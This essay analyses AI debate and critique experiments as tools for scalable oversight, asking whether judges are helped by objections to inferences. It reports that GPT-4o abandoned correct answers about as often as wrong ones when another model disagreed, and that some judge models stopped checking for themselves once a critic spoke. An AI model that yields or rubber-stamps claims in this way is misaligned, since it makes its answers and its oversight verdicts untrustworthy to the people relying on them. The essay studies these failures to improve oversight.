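| What the judge receives | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 19.6% |
| A debate between fixed positions | 49.2% |
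| Two separate explanations, with no interaction | 57.0% |
| The discussion of cruxes | 62.1% |

The new method beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of models, judge and question set, and in 11 of 12 when the researchers balanced the questions so that each model started out right about half the time. One of the two answers was always right, and debate did no better than choosing between them at random. It did worse than showing the judge both explanations.

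The judges hardly ever ruled on a disputed inference, so this result doesn't show that judges do better once someone has isolated one for them. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, only 12 of 619 discussions ended in disagreement, and GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer in all but two of the other 607. The 62.1% therefore mostly measures how often the models came to agree on the right answer. A judge who always sided with the more accurate model of each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time.

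The models also did not always change their answers for good reasons. GPT-4o yielded to the other model whether or not its own reasoning was at fault. The reported frequencies imply that it gave up right answers 86% of the time and wrong answers 87% of the time. Kimi K2 Thinking was more discerning, giving up right answers 27% of the time and wrong ones 48% of the time.

Jiang and colleagues do not divide their results by type of crux. They ask the models for any concrete conflict, such as a numerical discrepancy, a conceptual disagreement or an unstated assumption, and don't require them to label it as a dispute about a premise or an inference. The models recorded an explanation and a winner for each conflict, so someone could sort the records to see which kind of dispute they settled correctly. The method also relies on both models trying to find the truth, whereas recursive debate needs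 an inference objection mainly because a defender may not be trying to.

### Judges who check and judges who repeat

An objection helps only if the judge examines it. Elasky and colleagues read samples of judges' written reasoning, and all of it for some pairings, to see how often judges that reached the right verdict had worked through the problem themselves. In the two pairings where the critic didn't help, these judges did so much less often after a critic had spoken.

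| Judge | Checked for itself, no critic | Checked for itself, with a critic |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 67–82% | 16–31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61–67% | 25–53% |
| The three judges that a critic helped | 78–100% | 91–100% |

In a recursive debate, a judge who repeats the debaters' claims without checking them might uphold an inference objection because the challenger sounded confident, or dismiss it because the defender did. The critics in these two pairings also had no advantage over the judges, so the experiment can't show whether more checking would have been enough to make the critics useful.

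Where critics did help, the share of wrong answers that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right answers they rejected barely changed. This is encouraging for recursive debate, since allowing objections is worthwhile only if judges don't start upholding frivolous ones. But these critics could agree with an answer they thought was right, whereas a challenger in a zero-sum debate has to attack it anyway.

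The three judges that benefited from a critique gave the same verdict after one critique as after further rounds of argument in 94% to 99% of cases. Further argument between the same two models about the same answer seems to add little. This is one reason to narrow the question from round to round, though the experiment did not test narrowing.

Most of the objections were of a third kind, which denies the claim directly. For a programming problem, a good critic would give an input on which the proposed program fails. This shows that the program is wrong without identifying the faulty step in the proposer's reasoning. It works because the judge can trace the program on that input. But no single test would settle whether a modelling assumption is justified, so the challenger would have to find the fault in the argument.

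### How often debaters dispute the inference

One system does make its debaters say what kind of objection they are raising. Giovannelli and Kent (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, had language models debate questions with no agreed answer, such as whether free will exists. Each model writes its position as a set of claims. For every claim, it must list the premises, a single inference step and the conclusion, so an opponent can attack the inference specifically. Each attack must have one of three ASPIC+ labels: undermining for premises, undercutting for inferences, or rebutting for conclusions. A separate model then decides whether the attack succeeds.

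In the main tests, two copies of OpenAI's o4-mini played an empiricist and a believer in the supernatural. They debated free will over five rounds, ten times under each of three standards of judgement. On average, each debater made about 25 attacks per debate:

| Type of attack | Average number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Undermining | 15.2 | 62% |
| Undercutting | 8.5 | 34% |
| Rebutting | 0.9 | 4% |

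The proportions hardly changed with the role or the standard. If the rules had allowed only premise objections, about a third of the attacks would have been impossible or would have had to take another form. However, the labels don't exactly match the two objections in recursive debate. Giovannelli and Kent count a circular definition as a target for undercutting. They count the complaint that a claim is stronger than its evidence warrants as undermining, although it is close to an inference objection. The instructions also suggested specific strategies under each label, which probably influenced how often the models used them.

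The reported success rates are broken down by debater and by standard of judgement, but not by type of attack. With a judge that considered only logic, 59% of all attacks succeeded, 34% failed and the rest remained unresolved. Nobody knows how many of those rulings were right, because the questions have no answer key.

Some of the published rulings concern inferences. In one, the believer argues that certain brain activity before a decision is random noise, and concludes that this leaves room for choices that nothing determines. The empiricist asks why noise would support that conclusion. The judge upholds the attack, finding that a premise is missing because something else could still determine the choice.

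In another ruling, the judge rejects an objection to an inference. The empiricist defines free will as responding to reasons without being coerced, then cites experiments in which people respond to reasons. The believer calls this circular. The judge replies that defining a term and then testing whether something fits the definition is valid. That seems right, and it suggests that a believer who thinks free will means more than responding to reasons should have disputed the definition, which is a premise.

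In a third ruling, the judge gave equal weight to logic and ethics, so the conclusion itself affected the verdict. The believer objected that brain signals can predict a choice without determining it. The empiricist cited experiments in which stimulating the brain changed people's decisions, and the judge agreed that this answered the objection. But it marked the empiricist down because it thought denying free will undermines moral autonomy, and ruled for the believer by 0.8 to 0.5. This judge was following instructions, unlike the people in the 1983 experiments, who let the conclusion affect their verdicts by mistake, but in both cases an argument that had met the objection could still lose.

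### The comparison that is missing

Neither OpenAI's early trials nor these later experiments compared debates that allow an inference objection with otherwise identical debates that don't. Giovannelli and Kent varied the judge's standards, the number of debaters and the topic, but always allowed all three types of attack. The case for the inference objection therefore rests on the proof that an invalid decomposition can win without it, and on OpenAI's experience with players who used such decompositions.

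A direct test would need arguments with known faults. Researchers could write two decompositions for each of a set of false claims, one with a false subclaim and a valid inference, and the other with true subclaims that don't establish the claim. Half the claims should sound true to the judges and half should sound false. Some debates would let challengers dispute only premises, and the others would let them dispute the inference as well. The test would also need true claims with sound support, including some surprising ones, and challengers with a reason to attack those claims.

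The experiment would measure how often an ordinary judge decides correctly when the subclaims are true but insufficient to establish the claim, and the challenger can point to the gap. It would also measure how often an honest defender loses because the judge sees a gap that isn't there.
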